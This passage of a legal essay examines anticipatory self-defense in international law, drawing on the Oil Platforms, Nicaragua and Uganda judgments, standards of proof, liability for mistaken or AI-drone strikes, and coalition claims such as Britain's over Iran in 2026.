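The main objection to the last-window approach is that it relies on a judgment about the defender's convenience instead of evidence about the attacker. The window depends partly on the defender's weapons. A could wait until August if it had bombs that could penetrate the tunnels, so a poorly armed state may gain a right to strike months before a well-armed one. A might also bring its own deadline closer by retiring the bombers that could carry out the strike later.

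B may be moving its missiles into tunnels because it fears an attack. If that move alone gave A the right to strike, B would risk attack whenever it tried to protect its forces.

Supporters reply that a state's last chance to act matters only if its opponent has committed itself to attack. This is a good answer in principle because it rules out striking an opponent that is only protecting its missiles or building a reactor. It also prevents a state from claiming a legal right to strike just because its own time to act is running out.

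Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, goes further and would drop the imminence requirement. Writing mainly about domestic criminal law, he argues that if force is the only way to stop an attack, the requirement prevents the victim from defending himself. His argument is persuasive if we already know that force is the only way, but governments rarely know this months ahead, when the other side may still change its mind, run out of money or lose power.

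The reply to the main objection has a similar weakness in practice, because commitment is the hardest condition to prove and the defender is the first to judge it, usually from secret intelligence. Ministers who hear that the missiles will be out of reach next week will be under pressure to treat ambiguous evidence as proof that B has decided to attack. An adviser can reduce that risk by asking the intelligence agencies to assess B's commitment in writing before anyone tells them when the last chance to act will pass.

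## Necessity, proportionality, proof and liability for mistakes

Even when an attack is imminent, force is lawful only if it is necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if no peaceful means would stop the attack, and proportionate if it goes no further than the defense requires. All self-defense must meet these conditions, but they are harder to apply in advance, because a government must compare its strike with an attack that has not happened. If it gets the facts wrong, it may owe compensation, and its leaders could in theory face prosecution.

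### What counts as having tried other means

Necessity in this sense limits self-defense. It differs from the plea of necessity, which is an excuse for breaching a duty in order to avert a grave peril.

A state need not try alternatives that could not work in the time left, but it needs a reason for each one it skips. In the dawn case, A has a good reason not to warn B if it fears that a warning would make B launch early. That reason would be less convincing if A had known about the plan for months.

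In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice (2003) judged necessity partly by whether the United States had complained to Iran before using force. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, the US Navy destroyed several Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf, claiming that Iran used them to coordinate attacks on shipping. The United States had repeatedly protested to Iran about mines and attacks on ships, but the judges saw no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. This suggested to the judges that the United States had not considered it necessary to attack them. The navy had also hit one platform as a "target of opportunity" that was not in its original plan, which made it hard to argue that defending American ships required destroying it.

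The United States asked the court to allow it some discretion in judging what its security required. The judges replied that necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective", so a government's good faith is not enough. An adviser should therefore ask what the government has demanded of the other side, and whether those demands concerned the attack and the target now under discussion.

### Negotiations that are still open

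Ongoing negotiations weaken a claim of necessity, since a peaceful means might still work. They do not always defeat it, because an attacker can negotiate to gain time. In December 1941, Japanese diplomats were still holding talks in Washington while Japan's navy sailed toward Pearl Harbor.

The adviser has to judge whether the talks could stop this attack in time. Negotiations over B's long-term weapons program may have no bearing on an order to fire tomorrow. They matter much more if the attack is months away and A is relying on the last-window argument. If the next meeting is before the window closes, A must explain why it could not wait. Israel faced this problem in June 1967, when it struck two days before an Egyptian vice president was due in Washington.

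A government's own statements can also count against it. If ministers have told reporters that talks are going well, the government will struggle to argue later that diplomacy had failed. A negotiating deadline that the government set itself does not help its case either, because a missed deadline is not evidence that the other state is about to attack.

### Measuring force against an attack that has not happened

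Lawyers disagree about what defensive force must be proportionate to. One view is that a state may use whatever force is needed to halt the attack. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who studied state responsibility for the UN's International Law Commission, took this view in 1980, reasoning that stopping an attack may take more force than the attacker used.

On the other view, the defender's force must roughly match the harm of the attack. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, treats this as the established rule. He cites Dinstein, who compared the force each side used and the resulting casualties and damage.

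The International Court of Justice has made comparisons of this kind. In April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors, but killed no one. Four days later the United States launched Operation Praying Mantis, which attacked oil platforms and destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The judges considered the attack on the platforms as part of the whole operation, and found that neither was a proportionate response to the mining of one ship. They thought that a smaller attack on platforms in October 1987 might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

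Uganda's operation in the Congo failed on both views. The International Court of Justice observed in 2005 that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border did not seem proportionate to cross-border raids or necessary to stop them.

A state that strikes first can compare the harm it causes only with an estimate of the harm it would have suffered. If A expects a nuclear attack, almost any conventional bombing would cause less harm, so the comparison hardly limits A. It is more useful to ask what would halt the attack. In the dawn case, A could destroy the missiles, their launchers and perhaps the post that would order the launch, but it would have no comparable reason to destroy B's power stations.

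But the halting test can also allow too much. Suppose B plans a raid on a border post, and A concludes that only overthrowing B's government would reliably prevent it. A war to prevent one raid would be grossly disproportionate, even if A was right that nothing less would work. It is therefore safest to apply both tests, so that A uses the least force likely to halt the attack, and doesn't use even that if it would cause far more harm than the attack. A should also define the attack narrowly, because if it aims to stop B from ever attacking again, the force "required" has no obvious limit.

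Leys gives an example in which the two views conflict. An unmanned weapon detects an attack that threatens only the weapon, and the attack can be stopped only by firing at people. Leys thinks proportionality may require the weapon not to fire, because the attack would destroy property while the response would kill. If all that mattered were halting the attack, the weapon could fire.

### What the United States could not prove

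The Oil Platforms judgment also shows how much evidence a court may expect. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed two platforms three days later. Iran denied firing the missile and suggested that Iraq had.

The court put the burden of proof on the United States. The American claim would fail if the evidence did not establish that Iran had fired the missile, and the judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired it.

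The American evidence had several weaknesses:

- The United States had satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites, but the judges did not find them clear enough.
- It had no fragments of the missile that hit the tanker, only an expert's statement based on fragments from similar attacks.
- A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later and had not seen the launch. The Arabic version of his statement also left out the direction of flight, which was the important point.
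- Shipping organizations and a defense journal had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know where they had got their information. They repeated an earlier warning that many reports may come from one source and are then worth no more than that source.

The United States also pointed out that Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, had threatened about three months earlier to attack Americans if they did not leave the region. The judges held that the threat did not show Iran was behind a later attack. This matters to a government planning a first strike, because a public threat is often the easiest evidence to find.

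The evidence about the *Samuel B. Roberts* was stronger. Navies clearing the area found mines whose serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, including some from an Iranian ship that American forces had boarded. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized this reasoning in her separate opinion to the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2003). She thought the evidence about the mine was weighty "on any test", and complained that her colleagues had dealt with it in a few lines without explaining how much evidence would have been enough. The only general agreement she found was that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. Her criticism is hard to answer, because a government can learn from the judgment that it must prove its case, but not how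 strong the proof must be.

### The "clear and convincing" standard

The most common proposal is that a state should have "clear and convincing" evidence before it uses force in self-defense. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, places this third among four standards that international courts have used:

- *Prima facie* evidence merely points toward the claim.
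- A preponderance of evidence makes the claim more likely than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes it substantially more likely than not.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves the claim virtually indisputable.

Green argues that the two lower standards are too weak for a decision that may start a war, especially because states are the first judges of their own claims. He considers proof beyond reasonable doubt unrealistic for a government that has to defend itself. He also thinks the court applied the clear and convincing standard in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases without naming it, but was inconsistent in its 2005 judgment on Uganda. There the judges required convincing evidence of some alleged attacks, but for an air operation at Kitona they seemed to require only that Uganda was more likely than not responsible.

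Green admits that his reading is tentative. The judges used the word "conclusive" about the mine, which could suggest a stricter standard than the one he infers. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) treats some of the court's varied phrases as different wordings of three standards. In a thesis at Lund University, Bills found that the court adapts its standard to the context and asks for "conclusive" evidence in some cases involving grave allegations.

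Governments have sometimes claimed to meet a high standard of proof. Green cites research by the American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell on the "compelling" or "convincing" evidence that the United States claimed to have before several strikes, including those on Libya in 1986 and on a factory in Sudan in 1998. Such claims are not proof, but they suggest that officials expected other governments to ask for strong evidence.

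The American, British and Australian governments have since endorsed a different standard, which comes from Bethlehem's principles and requires a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) warned that this might be even lower than a preponderance of evidence. It noted that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court need only a "reasonable basis" to open an investigation, much less than they need for a conviction. But Bethlehem added in a footnote that the conclusion must rest on credible information and "a high degree of confidence". Read with that footnote, the standard may be close to Green's, though it would help if the three governments said so.

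These standards developed mainly in disputes about past attacks. No one can prove that a future attack would have happened, especially after a strike has prevented it. But the adviser can ask for clear and convincing evidence of the facts that made the attack imminent, such as a working missile and an order to fire it.

### When a warning is usually wrong

Suppose a government suspects 2,000 foreign weapons programs, and 1 in 100 of them is preparing an attack. Its intelligence services flag 90 percent of the programs that are preparing attacks, but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. If they flag a program in state B, the probability that it is preparing an attack is only about 15 percent, because they flag 18 of the 20 dangerous programs and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones.

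The services flag 18 of the 20 dangerous programs and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 117 flagged programs, or about 15 percent, are therefore dangerous. Most of the warnings are false because harmless programs far outnumber dangerous ones. If the government bombed every flagged program, it would hit 99 harmless ones and miss two that were preparing attacks.

A warning of this kind does not meet even the preponderance standard. It is a good reason to collect more intelligence, demand an inspection or put forces on alert, but it cannot justify a strike. Ministers may find a 15 percent chance of a terrible attack intolerable, and that is a strong argument for acting quickly, but the law still requires evidence that this program is preparing an attack.

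If a second source is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the probability that a program both sources flag is dangerous rises to about 77 percent. A third such source would raise it to about 98 percent. But if all three rely on the same defector, the second and third add almost nothing, a danger the judges described in the Oil Platforms case.

The figure also depends on how common real attacks are among the cases under suspicion. If half of the suspected programs were preparations for an attack, a single warning would be right about 95 percent of the time. Intelligence agencies rarely know these numbers precisely, so a standard of proof cannot be a simple formula. An adviser can still ask how many similar cases the agency examined and how often its warnings have been false, because the number of real threats it catches is not enough to show how reliable a warning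 is.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the striker

Suppose State A had excellent evidence that State B was about to attack, but the order State A had intercepted was part of an exercise. State A destroyed State B's missiles and killed their crews. International lawyers disagree about whether State A broke the law.

Leys gives the stricter answer, that a reasonable mistake is normally no defense. He argues that force in self-defense must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and that it cannot be necessary if there was no attack. The statement in the Oil Platforms judgment that necessity is "strict and objective" supports him. But the judges were rejecting a claim to discretion and did not have to decide what happens when a careful government is deceived.

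On the more lenient view, a state acts lawfully if its mistake was honest and reasonable. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a decision to act in self-defense is judged by the information available at the time. Marko Milanovic, a general editor of the manual's planned third edition, has tentatively suggested a narrower excuse for on-the-spot reactions in emergencies like the one Webster described.

The usual example of mistaken self-defense is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, relying partly on the ship's computerized defense system, had mistaken the airliner for an attacking military aircraft. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. In 1996 the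 United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families without admitting liability. The episode gives some support to the view that a state may not be responsible for such mistakes, but the captain had only minutes to decide. Mistakes are harder to excuse when a cabinet has planned a strike for weeks and had time to check its evidence.

The strict answer also fits awkwardly with any right to anticipate an attack. A state that may act before an attack must be allowed to rely on evidence of what will happen, and such evidence can mislead even a careful government. But the lenient answer leaves B's people to bear the harm caused by A's error. A reasonable compromise would excuse A from wrongdoing but still require it to pay for the damage. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility leave room for this by providing that an excuse does not settle whether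 compensation is due.

### When an AI system makes the mistake

A state may soon face this problem without any person having decided to fire. Suppose A deploys armed underwater drones that fire when they detect an imminent attack. Two of B's warships pass peacefully through A's waters, and the drones misidentify them as attackers and sink them.

On the strict view, A is responsible, however well it tested the drones. Lawyers who would excuse a reasonable mistake have to look at what A did before the drones went to sea, because no official made a judgment at the moment of firing. Under one recent proposal, A would have to prove that it trained the system on enough good data and tested it in realistic conditions. Because errors could be so serious, A would also have to test the system against rival systems, have experts try to hack it, and demand very high confidence in its performance. If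 states thought this was more than reasonableness requires, they could adopt a higher standard of "abundance of caution".

High accuracy alone would not be enough. If the drones assess 1,000 harmless ships a year and are wrong about 1 in 1,000, they will still attack one harmless ship a year on average. Whether an error rate is reasonable therefore depends on how many ships the drones assess.

Sabotage makes responsibility harder to assign. If B secretly corrupts the data A uses to train its drones, and the drones then attack a cruise ship from state C, A may argue that the event was beyond its control. This argument is weak if ordinary security or testing would have revealed the tampering, but stronger if B altered the system after the tests and got past good defenses.

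Leys expects courts to rely more on objective evidence in such cases, because engineers often cannot explain why an AI system made a particular decision. If so, states would have a reason to build systems that keep detailed records. A drone that destroys itself when it hits its target could also destroy the only evidence that the attack was justified. Leys notes that governments may try to avoid responsibility altogether by claiming that the machine's act was not an act of the state. Other states should be wary of this argument, since it would reward governments for giving up control of their weapons.

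### The report to the Security Council

Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, which in practice can mean within days. The American letter about the first attack on the oil platforms was dated the day of the attack, while the letter about the killing of Soleimani came five days after his death.

Article 51 does not specify what the letter must contain or require the state to attach evidence. The 1987 letter described the missile attack on the tanker and earlier incidents, named the platform, and listed the hostile acts the United States attributed to the forces on it. The court later compared these claims with the evidence and asked whether the incidents together amounted to an armed attack. An adviser should therefore draft the letter as if it will be an exhibit in a later case. If the state acted before an attack, the letter should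 identify the expected attack and explain why other means would have failed.

The judges in the Nicaragua case warned that failing to report to the Security Council can count against a state's claim of self-defense. In the 2005 case against Uganda, the court noted that Uganda had not reported to the Council, in August and early September 1998, the events that it later claimed had forced it to defend itself.

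### Paying for an unlawful strike

A state that uses force unlawfully must make full reparation for the injury it caused. The International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million on February 9, 2022, more than sixteen years after rejecting Uganda's claim of self-defense. The award included $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for the loss of natural resources. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

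The court lacked reliable records for much of the damage, so it awarded a lump sum for each category. It rejected the claim for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole. The award covered killings, looting and other abuses as well as the unlawful use of force, so it does not show how much a state would owe for a mistaken strike on a single target. A UN commission paid out far more, about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue, for losses caused by the 1990 invasion of Kuwait.

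A state that was attacked may also defeat the attacker's claim of self-defense and still receive no reparation. Iran sought full reparation for the US attacks on its oil platforms, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003). But the court had jurisdiction only under a 1955 commercial treaty. Bekker (2003) reported in *U.S. attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justifiable as self defence* that the court ruled by 14 votes to 2 that the attacks were an unlawful use of force but did not violate that treaty. The platforms hit in 1987 had not been producing oil, and the United States had banned Iranian oil imports by the time of the 1988 attacks, so the judges found no interference with trade between the two countries.

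### Prosecuting leaders for aggression

Leaders can also be criminally responsible. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, defines the crime of aggression as planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression. Only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, so a pilot who follows orders is not guilty of this crime. The act's "character, gravity and scale" must also make it a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter.

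That threshold protects leaders in many doubtful cases. An invasion to annex a neighbor would easily meet it. A limited strike on missiles that seemed ready to launch probably would not, because many governments think the Charter allows it. A bombing campaign against a distant threat falls between these two cases. A leader who made an honest mistake of fact may also have a defense if it meant he lacked the required knowledge or intent, though his state could still owe compensation.

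The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression, which began in July 2018, is narrower than its jurisdiction over war crimes. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the court cannot prosecute aggression by nationals of a state that is not a party to the Rome Statute, or aggression on such a state's territory. China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States are not parties. Member states can also opt out, and in 2017 the members agreed that the court would not try nationals of members that had not ratified the amendments on aggression. At a review in July 2025, they failed to agree on removing these limits.

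No international court has convicted anyone of aggression since the trials that followed the Second World War. In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed an agreement to set up a special tribunal to try Russia's leaders for invading Ukraine, because the International Criminal Court could not try them for it.

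## Acting as a coalition

In March 2003 the White House listed nearly fifty countries in its coalition against Iraq, but their support did not make the invasion lawful. The legal case rested on three Security Council resolutions and would have been no stronger or weaker if the United States had invaded alone. The ban on force binds each state separately, so a state with no right to use force does not gain one by joining other states that also lack it.

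Partners with their own intelligence sources can improve the evidence, and a broad coalition usually meets fewer protests. But partners can also weaken the case for striking. If A's new ally can shoot down B's missiles or persuade B to back down, A has an alternative to force, and its last window of opportunity closes later. A coalition gains legal justification only if a member with its own right of self-defense asks for help, or if the Security Council authorizes the operation.

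### The victim has to ask

Under the Nicaragua judgment, an ally may use force only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. The International Court of Justice based this second requirement partly on the Rio Treaty, under which American states help "on the request of the State or States directly attacked". The charter of the Organization of American States treats aggression against one member as aggression against all, but the judges found no rule that let one American state defend another without a request.

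The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. Its operations against Nicaragua began in 1981, but El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack, or mention asking for American help, until August 1984. In April 1984, its representative had complained to the Security Council about Nicaraguan intervention without alleging an armed attack. Honduras complained of aggression but wanted a regional settlement, and Costa Rica stressed its neutrality. The judges drew no strict legal conclusion from the timing of El Salvador's statements, but treated it as evidence of what its government had believed at the time.

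Robert Jennings, the British judge, dissented. He agreed that the victim must need and want help, but thought it could be unrealistic to insist on a formal declaration and request. His objection is fair for a government under sudden bombardment but hardly applies to a planned first strike, because allies with time to plan a joint operation also have time to obtain a written request.

### Four allies, one of them threatened

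The court did not decide whether one state may help another that only expects an attack, because it had set aside the question of imminence. Lawyers who read Article 51 restrictively would say that it cannot. Those who read it more widely have little reason to limit anticipatory self-defense to the threatened state, since Article 51 puts individual and collective self-defense under the same condition. The threatened state would have to declare that it faces an imminent armed attack and ask for help.

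Suppose A, C, D and E are allies. B has ordered a missile attack on A at dawn and has no plans to attack the other three. A asks its allies to help it destroy the missiles. C sends bombers, D lets the bombers use an airfield, and E provides fuel and intelligence. C does not need to be in danger itself, but its right to bomb B depends entirely on A's right of self-defense. C's lawyers should therefore examine A's evidence for themselves.

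If it turns out that B had only a contingency plan, A's claim fails and C has used force unlawfully, even if it bombed only the missiles. In the Nicaragua case, the judges held that even strict compliance with necessity and proportionality would not have made the American operations lawful, because there had been no armed attack to respond to. C could argue that it made a reasonable mistake, but this defense is disputed, and weak if C never checked the evidence. D and E have not bombed anyone, but they may be responsible for helping C.

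C would also be acting unlawfully if the danger was real but A had not asked for help. A might prefer to negotiate, or fear that B would retaliate against A's cities for a war that C had started. Even with a request, C may do only what A's defense requires. This limit applies to the allies' combined force, since three air forces that each use enough force to stop the attack will together use far too much.

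The allies also cannot combine several distant threats into an imminent one. If B is hostile to all four states but has not decided to attack any of them, no attack is imminent. The law is less clear if A intercepts an order to attack one of the four but cannot tell which, and no court has considered this. The best answer is probably that an attack is imminent and that each state may ask the others for help, so that the real target will be among those that asked. All four should put their requests in writing before anyone acts.

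### Britain's claim in March 2026

Britain relied on collective self-defense after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. It had refused to let the United States use British bases for that attack. Iran then fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states. On March 1, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced in the UK Government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026) that the United States could use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers.

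In a legal summary published the same day, the UK Government (2026) said it was defending "regional allies who have requested support". British aircraft would intercept missiles and drones, while the United States would strike missile sites that Iran had used against those allies. The United States had asked to use the bases, but its request could not justify the strikes because it was not the victim Britain claimed to be defending. The United States separately told the Security Council that it was defending Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*), but Britain did not rely on that claim.

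The Gulf states behaved much more like victims than El Salvador had. Qatar reported an attack with 17 ballistic missiles and six drones by the afternoon of March 9, and claimed a right to respond under Article 51 (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar sends 7th identical letter to UN Security Council regarding latest developments*, 2026). Such a declaration is not enough by itself, so Britain also needed requests for help. Orakhelashvili's *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (2026) reports that Britain's letter to the Security Council cited requests from at least three Gulf states. An earlier post, the University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis*, had pointed out that the helping state must show that the victim made the request, and that more detail would have strengthened Britain's case.

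Adil Haque, an American law professor writing in Just Security (2026), thought that British interceptions were lawful but that lending bases to the United States was not. The United States could stop Iran's attacks on the Gulf states by ending its own attack on Iran, so in his view American force was not necessary to defend them. This argument is strong against the United States but less decisive against Britain, which could not end the war by itself, although it had chosen to act through the United States, which could.

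Other lawyers were more sympathetic to Britain's reasoning but doubted that it would work in practice. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) accepted that lending a base can be collective self-defense, but noted that the same bases and command structures supported the wider American campaign. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could distinguish the missile sites that threatened the Gulf from those that threatened Israel or American forces. American pilots might also find it hard to spare weapons aimed at their own side.

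### Iran's objection

Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK's self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026) reprints in full a letter of March 8 in which Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeed Iravani, replied to Britain. He argued that some of the states asking for help had let the United States use their territory to attack Iran. Under the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to attack a third state. He concluded that these states could not lawfully ask for help, and that Britain could not lawfully act on their requests.

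The legal premise is sound, because nobody has a right of self-defense against lawful self-defense, but the facts were in dispute. The Gulf states insisted that they had not allowed attacks from American bases on their territory. But Just Security noted that the command center for American air operations in the region is in Qatar, and that three American fighters supporting the campaign had been shot down over Kuwait by friendly fire. The Iranian Mission's *Letter dated 18 March 2026* (2026) complained to the UN about the use of Kuwait's territory and airspace.

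Even if Iran was right about a particular Gulf state, it could attack only what contributed to the assault on Iran. US Central Command listed airports, hotels and residential areas among the places Iran had hit. Attacking these would not help stop American bombers, so a state where Iran hit them could defend itself and ask Britain for help. Britain could also help any Gulf state that had stayed out of the war. Iran's objection therefore does not defeat the whole British claim, but it means Britain had to examine each request separately.

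On March 20 the British government said its agreement with the United States also covered missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Dawn's *UK approves US use of British bases to strike Iran missile sites* (2026). Orakhelashvili objected that Britain could not extend the Gulf states' earlier requests on its own. He thought much would depend on the position of the states whose ships were under attack. A state helping to defend another generally needs a new request if it relies on a new reason for using force.

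### Lending bases, fuel and intelligence

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. Every state is subject to the ban on force, so the second condition is easy to meet. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act, and lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the knowledge requirement. Haque argued that a government cannot escape responsibility by intending only the desirable results of its help.

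In the four-state example, D knows that C's bombers are leaving D's airfield to attack B. E is in a similar position if it refuels the bombers on the way or supplies the coordinates of the missiles. E would have a better defense if it had only sold C jet fuel months earlier under a routine contract, or shared a general assessment of B's army.

Partners that impose limits on their help have to decide how closely to check that those limits are respected. When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain helped to select or verify American targets, the junior defense minister Carns (2026) declined to comment in his written answer, *Iran*, citing operational security. Britain could not be sure that the United States was respecting its conditions without checking the targets, but checking them would make it hard for Britain to deny knowing what it was assisting.

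A state that lends its territory for another state's attack also risks being treated as an aggressor under the 1974 definition of aggression. Chatham House thought that merely allowing the use of a base might not make the host an aggressor. Orakhelashvili argued that Britain could not commit aggression by lending Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, because the island belongs to Mauritius. He still thought Britain would share responsibility for the damage caused by unlawful attacks from the island. His argument about territory would not apply to RAF Fairford, the other base Britain offered, because it is in England.

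The host state may also become a target. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, kept Starmer's policy, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said any base used to bomb Iran was a legitimate target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Armed forces ready to defend country after Iran threatens bases, UK says*. Orakhelashvili thought Iran could lawfully strike Diego Garcia only after the United States had ordered a particular unlawful attack and while the aircraft were preparing to leave or taking off. An earlier strike, he wrote, would itself be pre-emptive. A coalition that claims a broad right to act early should expect its opponent to claim the same right against its airfields.

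A partner also has to consider how the other state fights. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to the British attorney general about possible British involvement in violations of the law of war.

### Authorization by the Security Council

The Security Council is the only clear source of legal authority for preventive force, because it can act on a mere "threat to the peace". In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat. It has imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programs but has never authorized anyone to bomb those programs.

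In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorized force in Libya to protect civilians "under threat of attack", as government troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi. The Council could act before the troops entered the city, although a civil war was already under way. Russia and China abstained, and later complained that NATO had used the mandate to help overthrow the government. An authorization covers only what its text allows, and a coalition that goes further will probably find it harder to get another.

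The Security Council usually authorizes force with the words "all necessary measures". On March 11, 2026, after a proposal by the Gulf states, the Council demanded in a resolution that Iran stop its attacks on Arab states, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate* (2026). A condemnation or a demand like this does not authorize other states to bomb the attacker.

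The resolution also does not end the victim's right to defend itself, even though Article 51 preserves that right only "until" the Council has taken the necessary measures. In *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Qatar said that the attacks had continued after the resolution and that it kept its right to respond. This reading is sensible because a demand that the attacker ignores protects no one. In 1990 the Council affirmed Kuwait's right of self-defense while imposing sanctions on Iraq.

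The main weakness of Security Council authorization is that the veto makes it practically unobtainable against a permanent member or a close ally of one. In 2003 Tony Blair suggested that Britain might disregard an "unreasonable" veto on Iraq. Goldsmith, his attorney general, advised him that the law did not require a veto to be reasonable. If it did, any coalition blocked by a veto could judge the veto unreasonable and act anyway.

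### Regional bodies, NATO and the General Assembly

Under Article 53 of the UN Charter, a regional vote cannot replace the Security Council's authorization. This was the weak point in the American case for the Cuban quarantine. NATO also lacked the Council's authorization when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, and the Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3. The vote showed considerable political support for NATO, but it did not authorize the bombing. The Council praised a West African intervention in Liberia two years after it began. Some lawyers regard this as approval after the fact, but an adviser cannot count on getting it.

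Article 53 of the UN Charter does not restrict collective self-defense, so an alliance may help a member under attack without the Security Council's permission. Under Article 5 of NATO's 1949 treaty, members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may be less than force. Article 5 creates a duty to help but does not widen the right of self-defense, which comes from Article 51 of the Charter. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

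Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty provides for consultation when a member is threatened but not yet attacked. If A belonged to NATO and expected an attack at dawn, it could consult its allies and ask for help. Allies that accept anticipatory self-defense could join in, but Article 5 would not clearly oblige them to.

The General Assembly can condemn a strike, recommend sanctions or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, it also claimed a power to recommend collective action when a veto prevents the Council from acting. But under the resolution it could recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a mere threat. Most lawyers also doubt that a recommendation can make unlawful force lawful. On that view, even a large vote in A's favor would not give A's allies a right to strike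 if A had none.

### Agreeing to force in advance

States sometimes try to solve this problem by treaty, agreeing in advance to let foreign troops enter under stated conditions. A government can invite foreign troops today, but relying on its earlier consent is difficult if it has since changed its mind. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice quoted the International Law Commission's view that the ban on force is a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule, one that states cannot set aside by agreement. Article 103 of the Charter also gives members' Charter duties priority over their other treaties.

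In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right "to take action" to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece. Cyprus replied that "action" did not include force, and that if it did, the UN Charter would override the treaty. Even if Turkey was entitled to intervene at first, restoring the constitutional order could not justify occupying the north of the island for decades.

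The African Union's founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 troops for Burundi and raised the possibility of using this power if Burundi refused them. Burundi refused, and the union's leaders decided not to send the force. The safest view is that a treaty counts as advance consent only if it clearly covers the operation and the state has not withdrawn its consent. If the government objects when the troops arrive, the coalition should not rely on an earlier government's signature on the treaty.

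A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted them. If A, C, D and E agree to bomb any factory in the region that produces a certain missile, each may have consented to strikes on its own factories, but the agreement gives them no right to bomb B, which has not joined it. Likewise, members of a treaty permitting force against dangerous AI projects would still need the Security Council's authorization or a valid claim of self-defense to use force against a nonmember.

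## The steps applied: the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Officials and scholars defended the attacks by citing an imminent threat, a closing window of opportunity, a war already under way, past attacks by Iran and its allies, and the defense of Israel. An adviser has to test each argument separately because they depend on different facts, and some that were plausible in June 2025 were much weaker by February 2026.

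### The attacks and the state of the war

On the night of June 12, 2025, about 200 Israeli aircraft, along with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran, began attacking nuclear sites, missile facilities and airfields. The strikes also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, according to Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, an early legal analysis by the Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities in response. The first Israeli strikes reportedly did not damage the enrichment plant deep underground at Fordow, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organization that monitors the Council's work. On June 22 the United States bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later.

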